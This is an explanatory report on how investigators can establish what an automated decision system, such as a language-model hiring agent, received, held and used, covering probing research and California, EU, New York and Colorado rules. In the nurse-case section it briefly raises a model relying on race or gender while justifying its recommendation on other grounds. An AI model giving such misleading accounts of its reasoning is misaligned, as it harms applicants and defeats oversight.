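# Methods for verifying what an automated decision system understood at the time it acted

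## What it means to say a system understood something when it acted

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a physical action, or supplies an output on which the decision largely rests. Banks use them to refuse loans, employers to reject job applicants, and carmakers to steer cars. When a decision does harm, the person affected, a regulator or a court may want to know what the system took the facts to be when it acted. Investigators can read the records that the operator (the organisation using the system) stored at the time, run the same software again on the same inputs, change one input to see whether the decision changes, or examine the numbers that a neural network computes internally. Before doing any of this, they need to know what "the system understood X" could mean.

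Lawmakers define automated decision systems broadly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), California's privacy regulations cover any computing tool that processes personal data and wholly or largely replaces human decision-making. The National Law Review reads them to mean that even a spreadsheet can qualify. Cases are harder to classify when software produces a number and someone else refuses the application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is already a decision if a poor score leads a bank to refuse in almost all cases.

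### Where the picture of a case sits

Every automated decision system works from some representation of the case it is deciding, and where to find that representation depends on the system's design.

A rule engine, which applies rules that people wrote in advance, stores its picture of a case in ordinary data fields. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the Department of Human Services designed to recover overpaid welfare benefits, is an example. It relied heavily on "income averaging", as described in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, the country's financial regulator. The software spread a person's yearly earnings from tax data evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. A mismatch could produce a debt automatically. Suppose a casual worker earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing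 and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars for each one, including those for which she truthfully reported zero. The law required officials to consider what she actually earned in each fortnight, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An investigator could see the error at once by finding "500" in the field for a fortnight when she earned nothing.

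A statistical score gives an investigator less to examine. The CJEU described scoring as resting on the assumption that the past behaviour of people with comparable characteristics predicts an applicant's behaviour. The system's picture of the applicant therefore consists of her recorded characteristics and the weight the formula gives each one. A recorded characteristic can be wrong, but a single default or repayment does not show that the predicted probability was wrong. The company that refuses the applicant may also lack this information, because another company may have produced the score. SCHUFA kept its weightings secret, and the court observed that a bank receiving the score generally does not have them.

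A classic automated driving system turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of detected objects, each with a type, position and speed. Separate planning software then uses that list to choose a path. The planner cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, even if she appears clearly in the camera image.

Language-model agents are the hardest of the four. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and an agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can look up a record or send a message. Part of its picture of a case is readable, because the application, the instructions and the results of each look-up all reach the model as text. The rest is in its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing that text, and none of these is labelled "income" or "licence status". *Standards for Belief Representations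 in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers that move information from earlier words to later ones. The prediction of the next word depends only on the final vector at the last position, so anything that influences the prediction has to reach that vector.

### Representation

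An internal state of a network represents a feature of the case when it carries information about that feature, when the system uses the information to do its task, and when the state can be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapted this definition to language models from the philosophy of cognitive science. Machine-learning engineers often call any internal state a "representation", but that usage is too loose for an investigation because every state would then represent something.

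Harding's toy example shows why all this is needed. A model judges the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it only makes sense if some state inside the model tracks whether a word is a noun or a verb, the grammar judgement depends on that state, and the state had the wrong value for this word.

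*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives "carries information" an exact meaning using mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H is entropy, the average surprise in learning a variable's value. For example, half of all loan applicants might have a job, and an internal state R might take one of two values. If R always matches the applicant's job status, z, then H(R) is 1 bit, H(R | z) is 0, and R carries one bit about employment. If R varies independently of employment, the two entropies are equal and R carries no information about it. Mutual information describes how R behaves over many applicants. A claim about one decision also specifies which value R took for that applicant on that occasion.

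A system can carry information without using it. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing works, but a driver who navigates by it uses only the information about the streets. Parts of a neural network can likewise carry information that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in several languages and in images. This activity alone didn't show that the model used the feature, which could have been a by-product. But when researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge, which is evidence that the model used the feature.

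Whether the state must be able to be wrong is more contested. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws the standard contrast between carrying information and representing. Smoke carries information about fire, and on Fred Dretske's account a state cannot carry the information that there is a fire when there is none. Representation, however, has to allow for error. Yetman does not include the possibility of error among his conditions, arguing that accuracy by itself explains little. A map with correct highways and wrong side streets still serves a driver who stays on the highways. He has a point about explaining success, but an investigation usually starts from a suspected mistake, so a definition that leaves no room for mistakes would be of little use to it.

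Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more before they will speak of anything like a belief. They set four standards, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: it gives compatible answers to a claim, its negation and its paraphrases.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it.

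The demand for coherence came from a failed test of probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Probes had seemed to find a model's internal marker of truth, with accuracy above 80% on common facts. When the two philosophers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, which showed that the probes had not found truth. An investigator who reads "employed" from a model's activations should check that the same method does not read "unemployed" when the fact is worded differently in the file.

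### The dispute over the word

None of this amounts to understanding as most people use the word, and many critics deny that language models have any. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the sceptical case and finds the field "deeply divided". In John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules to produce fluent answers to questions in Chinese, without understanding either. Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Later critics called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they combine linguistic forms by probability without reference to meaning.

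Some sceptics also claim that the model is just a look-up table, an enormous list of memorised inputs and outputs. If so, there would be no representations to find, so this objection matters more to an investigator than Searle's does. Yetman answers with experiments. In one, researchers trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to continue games with legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on data missing a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, though a table would have had no entries for many of those positions. Herrmann and Levinstein add that training a model to predict text does not settle how it does so. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but also led them to keep track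 of some truths. They also accept that language models may turn out to have nothing that meets their four standards.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that shallow pattern-matching and richer internal structure can coexist in one network, so it is more useful to ask which mechanism produced the output on a given task. This is a reason for investigators not to rely on general results. Proof that a model can track employment status doesn't show that it did so when deciding a particular applicant's case.

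*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which a machine can understand in one sense of the word but not in another. That is a good reason to restate claims about what a system understood in terms that evidence can test. For example, "The system understood her to be unemployed" becomes "a state in the system had the value 'unemployed' for her case, and the decision depended on it". Evidence can bear on this version whether or not one accepts Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. The new version does not imply that the system grasped what a job is. Sceptics are also right that a model can write "I understood that she was unemployed" whether or not such a state ever existed. A similar difficulty applies to people. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) lists what a human approver understood among the things that cannot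 be established even when every record survives.

### Received, held, used

The restated claim breaks into three questions that apply to any of the four kinds of system: what information the system received about the case, what its internal state held about the case, and what it used, meaning that a different value would have changed the output. In Robodebt, the software received a yearly total, held an invented fortnightly figure and used that figure to raise a debt. The answers can differ in other ways too. A car may receive a clear image of a pedestrian but hold no object at that position, and a scoring formula may hold an applicant's postcode but give it no weight.

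It also matters when the evidence was created. Zhao separates the configuration declared before a run, which shows only what an agent could do, from the records made during and after the run, which show what it did. An agent's own log deserves less trust than one kept by a separate system that the agent cannot alter. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that even an unaltered record supports a finding only if it contains the relation on which the finding depends. For example, a log with the entries "record fetched" and "application rejected" establishes that both events happened, but not that one led to the other.

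Other evidence is produced later, when someone re-runs the system, changes an input or asks for an explanation. It shows how the system behaves at the time of the test, and it bears on the original decision only so far as the version, inputs and settings match. Asking a language model why it did something gives weak evidence of this kind. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that standard models start every run in the same state, with no memory of earlier runs, so a model questioned a week later composes its answer from whatever text it receives with the question. The reasoning a model writes out before reaching a decision does date from the time of the decision, though it may not match the process that produced the output.

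### The nurse case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a language-model agent to screen job applications. A nurse applies, and the agent looks up her professional licence and rejects her, even though the licence is valid. The rejection has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Received | Held | Used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing record | No licence record | No sign of a valid licence | The missing licence | Rejected |
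| Outdated record | An old copy of her record | Licence expired | The expired status | Rejected |
| Misreading | Her current record | Licence expired | The expired status | Rejected |
| Other reason | Her current record | Licence valid | Something else in the application | Rejected |

A missing record points to a fault in the connection between the agent and the register, and an outdated one points to a fault by whoever maintains the copy. A misreading is a fault in the model itself. The nurse needs to know which fault occurred to know who has to fix it. Harding similarly distinguishes errors in how a system processes its input from errors that arise because the environment is "uncooperative", and adds that philosophers disagree over whether the environmental kind counts as misrepresentation. The other reason might be harmless, such as a post that had already gone to someone else, or it might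 be unlawful. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this worry about hiring, where a model could rely on race or gender and justify its recommendation on different grounds.

The rejection does not favour any of these explanations over the others. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of how probable each makes the evidence. All four explanations, as described, make the rejection certain, so every ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A rejection letter that mentions the licence adds little, since the agent could produce the same sentence in every row of the table.

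A complete copy of what the look-up returned would do much better, because it would immediately expose a missing or outdated record. But no log of what the agent received can distinguish a misreading from a rejection for another reason, because both begin with the same current record.

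## What risk assessments and security audits show

An investigator looking into the nurse's rejection would probably start with documents the hospital already has because a law requires them. In a risk assessment, an operator describes a planned use of personal data and weighs its dangers against its benefits. In a security audit, an auditor examines how well the operator protects its systems and data. California requires both, and the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), lists what each document must contain in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, in force since 1 January 2026.

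### California's risk assessments

A business must carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated decision-making technology for a "significant decision" about someone, such as whether to hire them. One example in the regulations is a company that plans to film job interviews and let emotion-recognition software choose whom to hire.

Many systems fall outside this duty. Government bodies and many non-profits are not "businesses" under the rules, so a public hospital would not need an assessment. The definition also excludes technology whose output goes to a person who knows how to interpret it, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that leaving out tools that assist people misses much of the problem, because people tend to over-rely on automated systems. If a recruiter properly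 reviewed the agent's recommendation to reject the nurse, a private hospital might need an assessment only for another reason, such as its handling of sensitive personal information.

Where the duty applies, the business must write a report that states its specific purpose, the categories and sources of the personal information, and the outside companies that receive it. For automated decisions, the business must also identify the technology's logic, "including any assumptions or limitations of the logic", and how it will use the output.

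How much this reveals depends on the kind of system. If the designers of Robodebt, a government scheme in another country, had been required to complete the same entry, they would have had to write that the software assumes people earn the same amount every fortnight. Anyone familiar with casual work could have seen the error without opening any files. A language-model agent has no comparable formula to write down. The hospital could truthfully report that the agent reads each application, looks up the licence, rejects anyone without a valid one, and sometimes misreads records. That description would apply to every applicant, so it wouldn't show whether the agent misread this nurse's record.

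A business completes its risk assessment before processing starts, so the assessment cannot contain facts about a later case. The business must review it at least every three years and update it within 45 calendar days of a material change, meaning one that creates new harms, makes known harms more likely or more serious, or weakens a safeguard. A hospital that switched to a newer language model and judged the risks no greater would not have to update its assessment, which might therefore describe a model the hospital had stopped using by the time the nurse applied. Businesses that were already using such a system when the rules took effect have until the end of 2027 to write their first assessment, so an investigator today may find no assessment. The business must keep the original and every update for at least five years, which helps to establish which version was current on a given date.

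One assessment can also cover several activities if they are similar and carry similar risks. One example in the regulations is a toy shop that mails coupons to children in their birthday month and again every November. A hospital might similarly argue that one assessment covers its screening of nurses, porters and accountants, even though only some of those jobs involve a licence check.

The regulator will routinely see little of this. Starting in April 2028, businesses must submit the number of assessments they conducted, the categories of personal information involved, and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The CPPA or the state's Attorney General can demand the full reports, which the business must hand over within 30 days. The nurse cannot demand them, but a different part of the regulations gives her the right to a notice, to information about the decision and, in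 some cases, to an appeal.

According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, an earlier draft also required businesses to submit abridged assessments and to address the quality of the personal information they process. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November, Risk Assessment Edition* describes the quality requirement as a duty to outline the steps a company had taken to "maintain the quality" of information processed by automated tools. Of the deleted requirements, this one matters most in the nurse case, because a hospital that had to explain how it kept its copy of the licence register up to date would have had to put in writing how old that copy could get. The CPPA removed the quality requirement to simplify implementation for businesses and because commenters had asked it to.

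Another deletion makes the reports harder for outsiders to check. A business must still identify the benefits and negative impacts of its plan, but it no longer has to record them in the report. An investigator could learn from the report that the hospital decided to go ahead, but not how it weighed the risks.

### What a security audit examines

California requires audits of businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as those over a set size that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 people or households a year. The largest companies must complete their first reports, covering 2027, by April 2028, so no audit required by these rules exists yet.

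The auditor may work for the business but must be independent of the people who run its security. Audit findings must rest on evidence such as documents, interviews, and the auditor's own sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on managers' assertions. No comparable requirements apply to risk assessments, which the operator's own staff can write and approve. The rules therefore require stronger evidence for security audits than for risk assessments, even though risk assessments have more to do with how a decision was reached.

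The regulations list 18 components for the auditor to assess where they apply. They include passwords and other log-in checks, encryption, limits on who can see or change data, software updates, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission. They also include change management, which means controlling changes to the system, and the "centralized storage, retention, and monitoring of logs".

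Log access, log storage, change management and retention all matter to anyone who later wants to check a decision. Suppose the hospital's log shows that the register returned "expired" for the nurse. If any employee could edit the log unnoticed, someone might have changed that entry after she complained, so it would be weak evidence of what the agent received. Restricted access and central storage make such an edit harder to carry out and easier to detect. Good change management can help establish which version of the software was running that day. If the hospital deletes its logs after a month, there may be nothing left by the time she finds a lawyer.

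A good audit therefore gives an investigator more reason to trust that nobody altered the stored log entries. It gives weaker assurance that the log is complete. The component on logs covers how a business stores, keeps and monitors them, and nothing on the list requires a record of each look-up the agent makes and the answer it gets. A business could protect its logs perfectly and still have no entry for the licence check.

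Even a complete and protected log would not show what the model understood. The audit covers unauthorised access to personal information, unauthorised changes to it, and its loss. None of these occurs when an agent retrieves a valid licence and treats it as expired, because the correct software opened the correct record with permission. The hospital could therefore pass its audit even if the agent misread every tenth licence.

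### The European documents

The EU's AI Act has requirements similar to the California assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in employment. Developers must prepare technical documentation, and certain operators must assess how their planned use would affect people's fundamental rights. The documentation has an advantage over an assessment by an operator that bought its software, because the developer should know the system best. But both documents describe a system or its use, and neither records what happened in an individual applicant's case.

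Investigators also cannot yet demand them under the Act. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), from the trade association Leaseurope, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the uses covered by the delay.

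### New York's experience with mandatory audits

New York City has more practical experience with such duties. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they have had it audited for bias within the past year, published information about the audit and notified candidates.

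In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the web pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed, which turned up two more audits. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

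The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test. Two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell lawful silence from a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that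 employers send only to applicants. But even with a larger sample, an outsider could not tell whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law. If the hospital had published no audit, the nurse could not conclude that it had used software to screen her.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,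 NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that carries out these bias audits.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints. Its defence is hard to believe, because an agency that rarely receives complaints, and whose review covered only companies that had already published an audit, would see little non-compliance whether or not it was common. The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a separate state audit criticised the city for carrying out AI risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and for relying on its agencies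 to report which tools they use.

Existing audits are of limited use to a rejected applicant. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In their example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, a threshold known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

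Now suppose the tool would have advanced 50 men and 40 women if it had read every licence correctly, but it misread the licences of five of those men and four of those women. It would advance 45 men and 36 women, and the ratio would still be 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8. The audit result would be the same, even though nine people would have lost their chance because of a factual error.

The ratios can also be very uncertain because applicants often don't state their sex or race. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). With 50 such applicants in the example above, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick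 and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants who gave no answer are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Many reports also lacked the details needed to link them to a particular decision. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit on the hospital's website might include few or none of the hospital's own applicants. Auditors may use test data when they have too little real data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

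### What these documents can be expected to do

These instruments serve purposes other than reconstructing a single decision, and it is fair to judge them on those purposes too. Under California's regulations, the goal of a risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. Writing the assessment early helps because the business can still abandon the plan. Someone with a say in whether to proceed must review and approve the report, which makes it harder for the business to claim later that nobody considered the matter. Bias audits can reveal differences between groups, which are visible only across many decisions and so cannot be found in individual case files.

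This defence does not cover everything the CPPA removed. An out-of-date copy of a register is a risk before anyone applies, so a duty to describe data quality fits within a forward-looking assessment. The agency said it dropped this duty because of the burden on businesses, and did not argue that the information was irrelevant.

The table scores each document by what it could show about the nurse's rejection, assuming the hospital had to produce it and did so properly.

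| Document | Received | Held | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | Planned sources and categories of data | Nothing | The intended logic, which the agent may not have followed |
| California security audit | Whether a log of the look-up is likely to be intact | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU technical documentation and rights assessment (from December 2027) | General description only | Nothing | General description only |
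| New York bias audit | Nothing | Nothing | At most a pattern across groups |

The risk assessment is the most useful of these to the nurse, mainly because of its entry on data sources. If the hospital wrote that the agent consults a copy of the register that staff refresh once a month, an outdated record becomes a much more plausible explanation for her rejection. If it wrote that the agent queries the live register, a log showing an old copy would prove that the system did not work as described, and the report would list the people who approved that description.

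## What notices, access requests and appeals show

Depending on where she applied, the nurse may have a right to a notice that the employer uses software, to an explanation of the result, to a copy of her data, and to a review by a person. All except the notice concern her own application.

### California: the notice before use

Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a note from a US law firm. The rules use the same definitions as the state's risk assessments, so a public hospital has no duties to the nurse under them, and neither does a private hospital whose recruiters properly review each recommendation. Small companies may also be exempt, because the rules cover only companies that meet at least one of three thresholds listed in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026): yearly revenue of about $28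 million, personal information on 100,000 people or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

A hospital covered by the rules must notify the nurse no later than when it collects the information its agent will process. The notice must state the specific purpose, the categories of personal information that affect the output, and how the hospital uses that output, including whether it is the only factor in the decision. If the notice mentions a licence check, she can look up her own entry in the register and have any error fixed before she applies.

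The hospital writes this notice before it has her application, so the notice contains nothing about her case. But if the hospital later explains the rejection by a gap in her employment history, and the notice does not list employment history among the categories that affect the output, either the notice or the explanation is wrong.

### California: the access request

After the rejection, the nurse can ask how the system reached its result. The CPPA regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) require the answer to "enable a consumer to understand how the ADMT processed their personal information" to produce an output about them. The answer "may include" the parameters that generated the output and the output itself. The hospital must also explain how it used the output and what part any person played.

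How much the hospital must tell her depends on the words "may include". It could write that its agent compares each application with the requirements of the post, including a valid licence, and that it recommended rejecting hers. Or it could write that the agent retrieved a register entry with an expiry date still in the future and treated the licence as expired. The second answer would establish that the agent misread the record, but the hospital could give it only if it had kept a copy of what the look-up returned. The first is consistent with all four explanations of her rejection. It arguably falls short of the rule, because it hardly lets her understand what happened to her own information, but the regulations do not clearly require the detail in the second.

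"Parameters" is also an awkward word for a language model. Engineers use it for the numbers a network learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and a list would be useless to the nurse. Elsewhere the regulations refer to parameters that "affected the outputs with respect to the consumer", which suggests that the CPPA meant something closer to factors, such as licence status or years of experience. A scoring formula has a short list of factors, each with its weight. For a language-model agent, someone would have to work out which parts of the application affected the output, and the regulations give no method for doing so.

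A business may leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its security or fraud defences. This exemption should do little to hide what the agent received, since a register entry about the nurse would hardly count as the hospital's trade secret. It is more likely to hide what the agent used, because the hospital or its supplier might claim secrecy for the agent's instructions for ranking applicants. Suppliers must help the hospital answer by handing over, or giving it access to, the personal information they collected under their contract, which matters if the supplier keeps the copy of the register.

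The regulations also allow an averaged answer. If a business has used a system on the same person more than four times in 12 months, it may summarise the outputs and describe the parameters that affected them on average. A nurse who applied for several posts at one hospital group could easily pass that number. If the system rejected most of her applications for lack of ward experience and one because of an error about her licence, the averaged explanation would cite experience and could omit the licence error. The people whom a system judges most often, such as agency workers and gig drivers, may therefore get the least precise account of any one decision.

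### California: the appeal

In principle, businesses must let people opt out of automated decisions, but a business can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider whatever the person submits, and have authority to change the decision.

The nurse may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. An employer does not have to offer either for a hiring decision if it uses the system solely to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and the system "works for the business's purpose" without unlawful discrimination. The employer has to name this exception in the notice it gives before using the system, so she would at least know why she cannot appeal.

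Whether the exception applies depends partly on the fact she wants to establish, because an agent that often misreads licences arguably does not work for the hospital's purpose. If it does not, the hospital should have offered her an opt-out or an appeal. To argue this she would need evidence of other misreadings, and other applicants' appeals would have been a good way to find it. The exception therefore removes some of the evidence needed to tell whether it applies. The CPPA could have avoided this by requiring employers to test their systems' factual accuracy before relying on the exception.

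### Colorado: who is covered, and who can enforce

Colorado's ADMT Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026) also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers more systems than California's rules do. It applies to tools that an organisation uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, provided the output materially influences the result. The hospital is not automatically exempt if a recruiter reviews the agent's recommendation, and the Act has no minimum organisation size.

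Hospitals may be exempt for a different reason. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt, according to an alert published by Mondaq (2026), and HIPAA covers most US hospitals. The rest of this account assumes that the exemption does not apply to the nurse's employer, which might be a company that staffs private homes.

The rules on "material influence" can help an investigator determine whether a recruiter used the agent's output or reached the same view alone. Under the October draft of the state's regulations, officials would presume material influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output, such as a score or recommendation, and then decided in line with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses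 correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer can agree with a tool for independent reasons.

The objection is logically sound, but the employer is usually the only party that can show what its recruiter did, and a presumption gives it a reason to keep the evidence. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker never consulted the output, or independently analysed substantial primary evidence, but it would need to have recorded this at the time. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) indicates that the final version is still broad enough to cover a manager who mainly interviews the candidates whom a tool ranked highest.

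Colorado's Department of Law adopted the regulations on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They become final 20 days after publication, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay their effect. xAI has 28 days from adoption, until about 17 December, to ask a federal court to block the Act, though it may decide not to, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

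Meanwhile, a court order of 27 April restrains the state's Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, so the nurse cannot sue under it herself. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order bars enforcement, including investigations, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. On that reading, an employer that sends the nurse no explanation in January might never face enforcement for it, even if the state wins.

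### Colorado: the notice after a rejection

Within 30 days of rejecting the nurse, the employer must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell her how to request more information, including the system's name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of the personal data. The version number could be the most useful item for anyone who later wants to rerun the same software.

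The Act does not mention reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required employers to give the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity". In the draft's examples, a reference to internal policies is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. By that standard, "licence status" would probably have been enough for the nurse, and an employer could truthfully give that reason whether the record was missing, outdated or misread.

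*Making review rights usable* (Contestability, 2026) summarises a comment filed by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, that shows what better reasons would look like. An applicant told that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check, but if she is told that the system counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. For example, an agent may have recommended rejecting an applicant because it took her licence to be expired, while the recruiter accepted the recommendation because there were plenty of other candidates.

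The August draft was stricter about inferences. If a principal reason rested on one, the employer had to identify both the inference and the data it was based on. If an agent misread a nurse's licence as expired, the employer would have to report that conclusion alongside the register entry with its future expiry date, and the nurse would see the mistake at once. But the employer would do this only if it realised that "expired" was the agent's inference. If it trusted the agent, it would report the expiry as a fact from the register.

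Lawyers disagree about how much of this remained in the October draft. Mondaq's alert reports that the department dropped the separate duty to give principal reasons and kept the phrase only in some examples. A guide for employers in the National Law Review (2026) lists the principal reasons, together with any score or inference used, among the required contents of a notice. If Mondaq is right and the adopted rules kept the change, the nurse can insist on a description of the agent's role but perhaps not on the reason it recommended rejecting her.

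Other parts of the October draft would help the nurse tell the explanations apart. The notice would have to disclose whether the system had worked with incomplete information and, according to the employers' guide, what was missing. That would identify a missing licence record if the employer's software detected the gap. On request, the employer would also have to name its data sources within 15 days. Crenshaw called this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and asked for categories, such as "public records", instead of names. The burden is real, but "public records" covers both the live register and a monthly copy of it, and the nurse needs to know which one the system used if the record was outdated.

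The August draft contained an even stronger rule. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), an employer would be out of compliance if it could not explain how the system had influenced the decision, or could not accurately explain the principal reasons. This is a reasonable demand for a scoring formula. An employer using a language model can always produce an explanation by asking the model for one, but has no simple way to know whether it is accurate. Enforced literally, the rule would have required employers to check their explanations against evidence from the system, or to stop using systems they could not check.

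### Colorado: data, correction and review

The nurse can also ask for her data. The October draft counted a system's final score, classification, recommendation or other inference as personal data that the employer must produce. Crenshaw replied that competitors or fraudsters could use such outputs to reconstruct a model's logic. That is plausible if someone collects thousands of credit scores, but a single entry reading "licence expired" reveals nothing about how the model works. The nurse would learn from it what the agent concluded, but not whether that conclusion led to her rejection.

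She can then ask the employer to correct factually wrong data, but the Act excludes opinions, predictions, scores and protected evaluations from this right. If the employer's copy of the register was out of date, she can have it corrected. But if the agent misread an accurate record, the mistake is in the agent's conclusion, which the employer might argue is an evaluation it does not have to change. The nurse could reply that "expired" is a statement of fact, and she would have the better argument, but the Act does not settle the point.

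If the employer replies that there is nothing to correct, and confirms that its record shows a valid licence and showed one on the day of the decision, the nurse can rule out a missing or outdated record, which leaves a misreading or some other reason.

Her last step is human review, which Colorado defines more tightly than California does. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. In the October draft, a reviewer could use ordinary software to summarise the file. This is risky for a licence check because a reviewer who relies on a summary that repeats the agent's mistake will repeat it too. The duty to consider primary evidence should lead the reviewer to check the register itself.

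An employer has to offer review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, an employer that refuses on this ground has to support its decision with specific evidence. Looking up one licence takes minutes, so the nurse should win a dispute over whether review is commercially reasonable.

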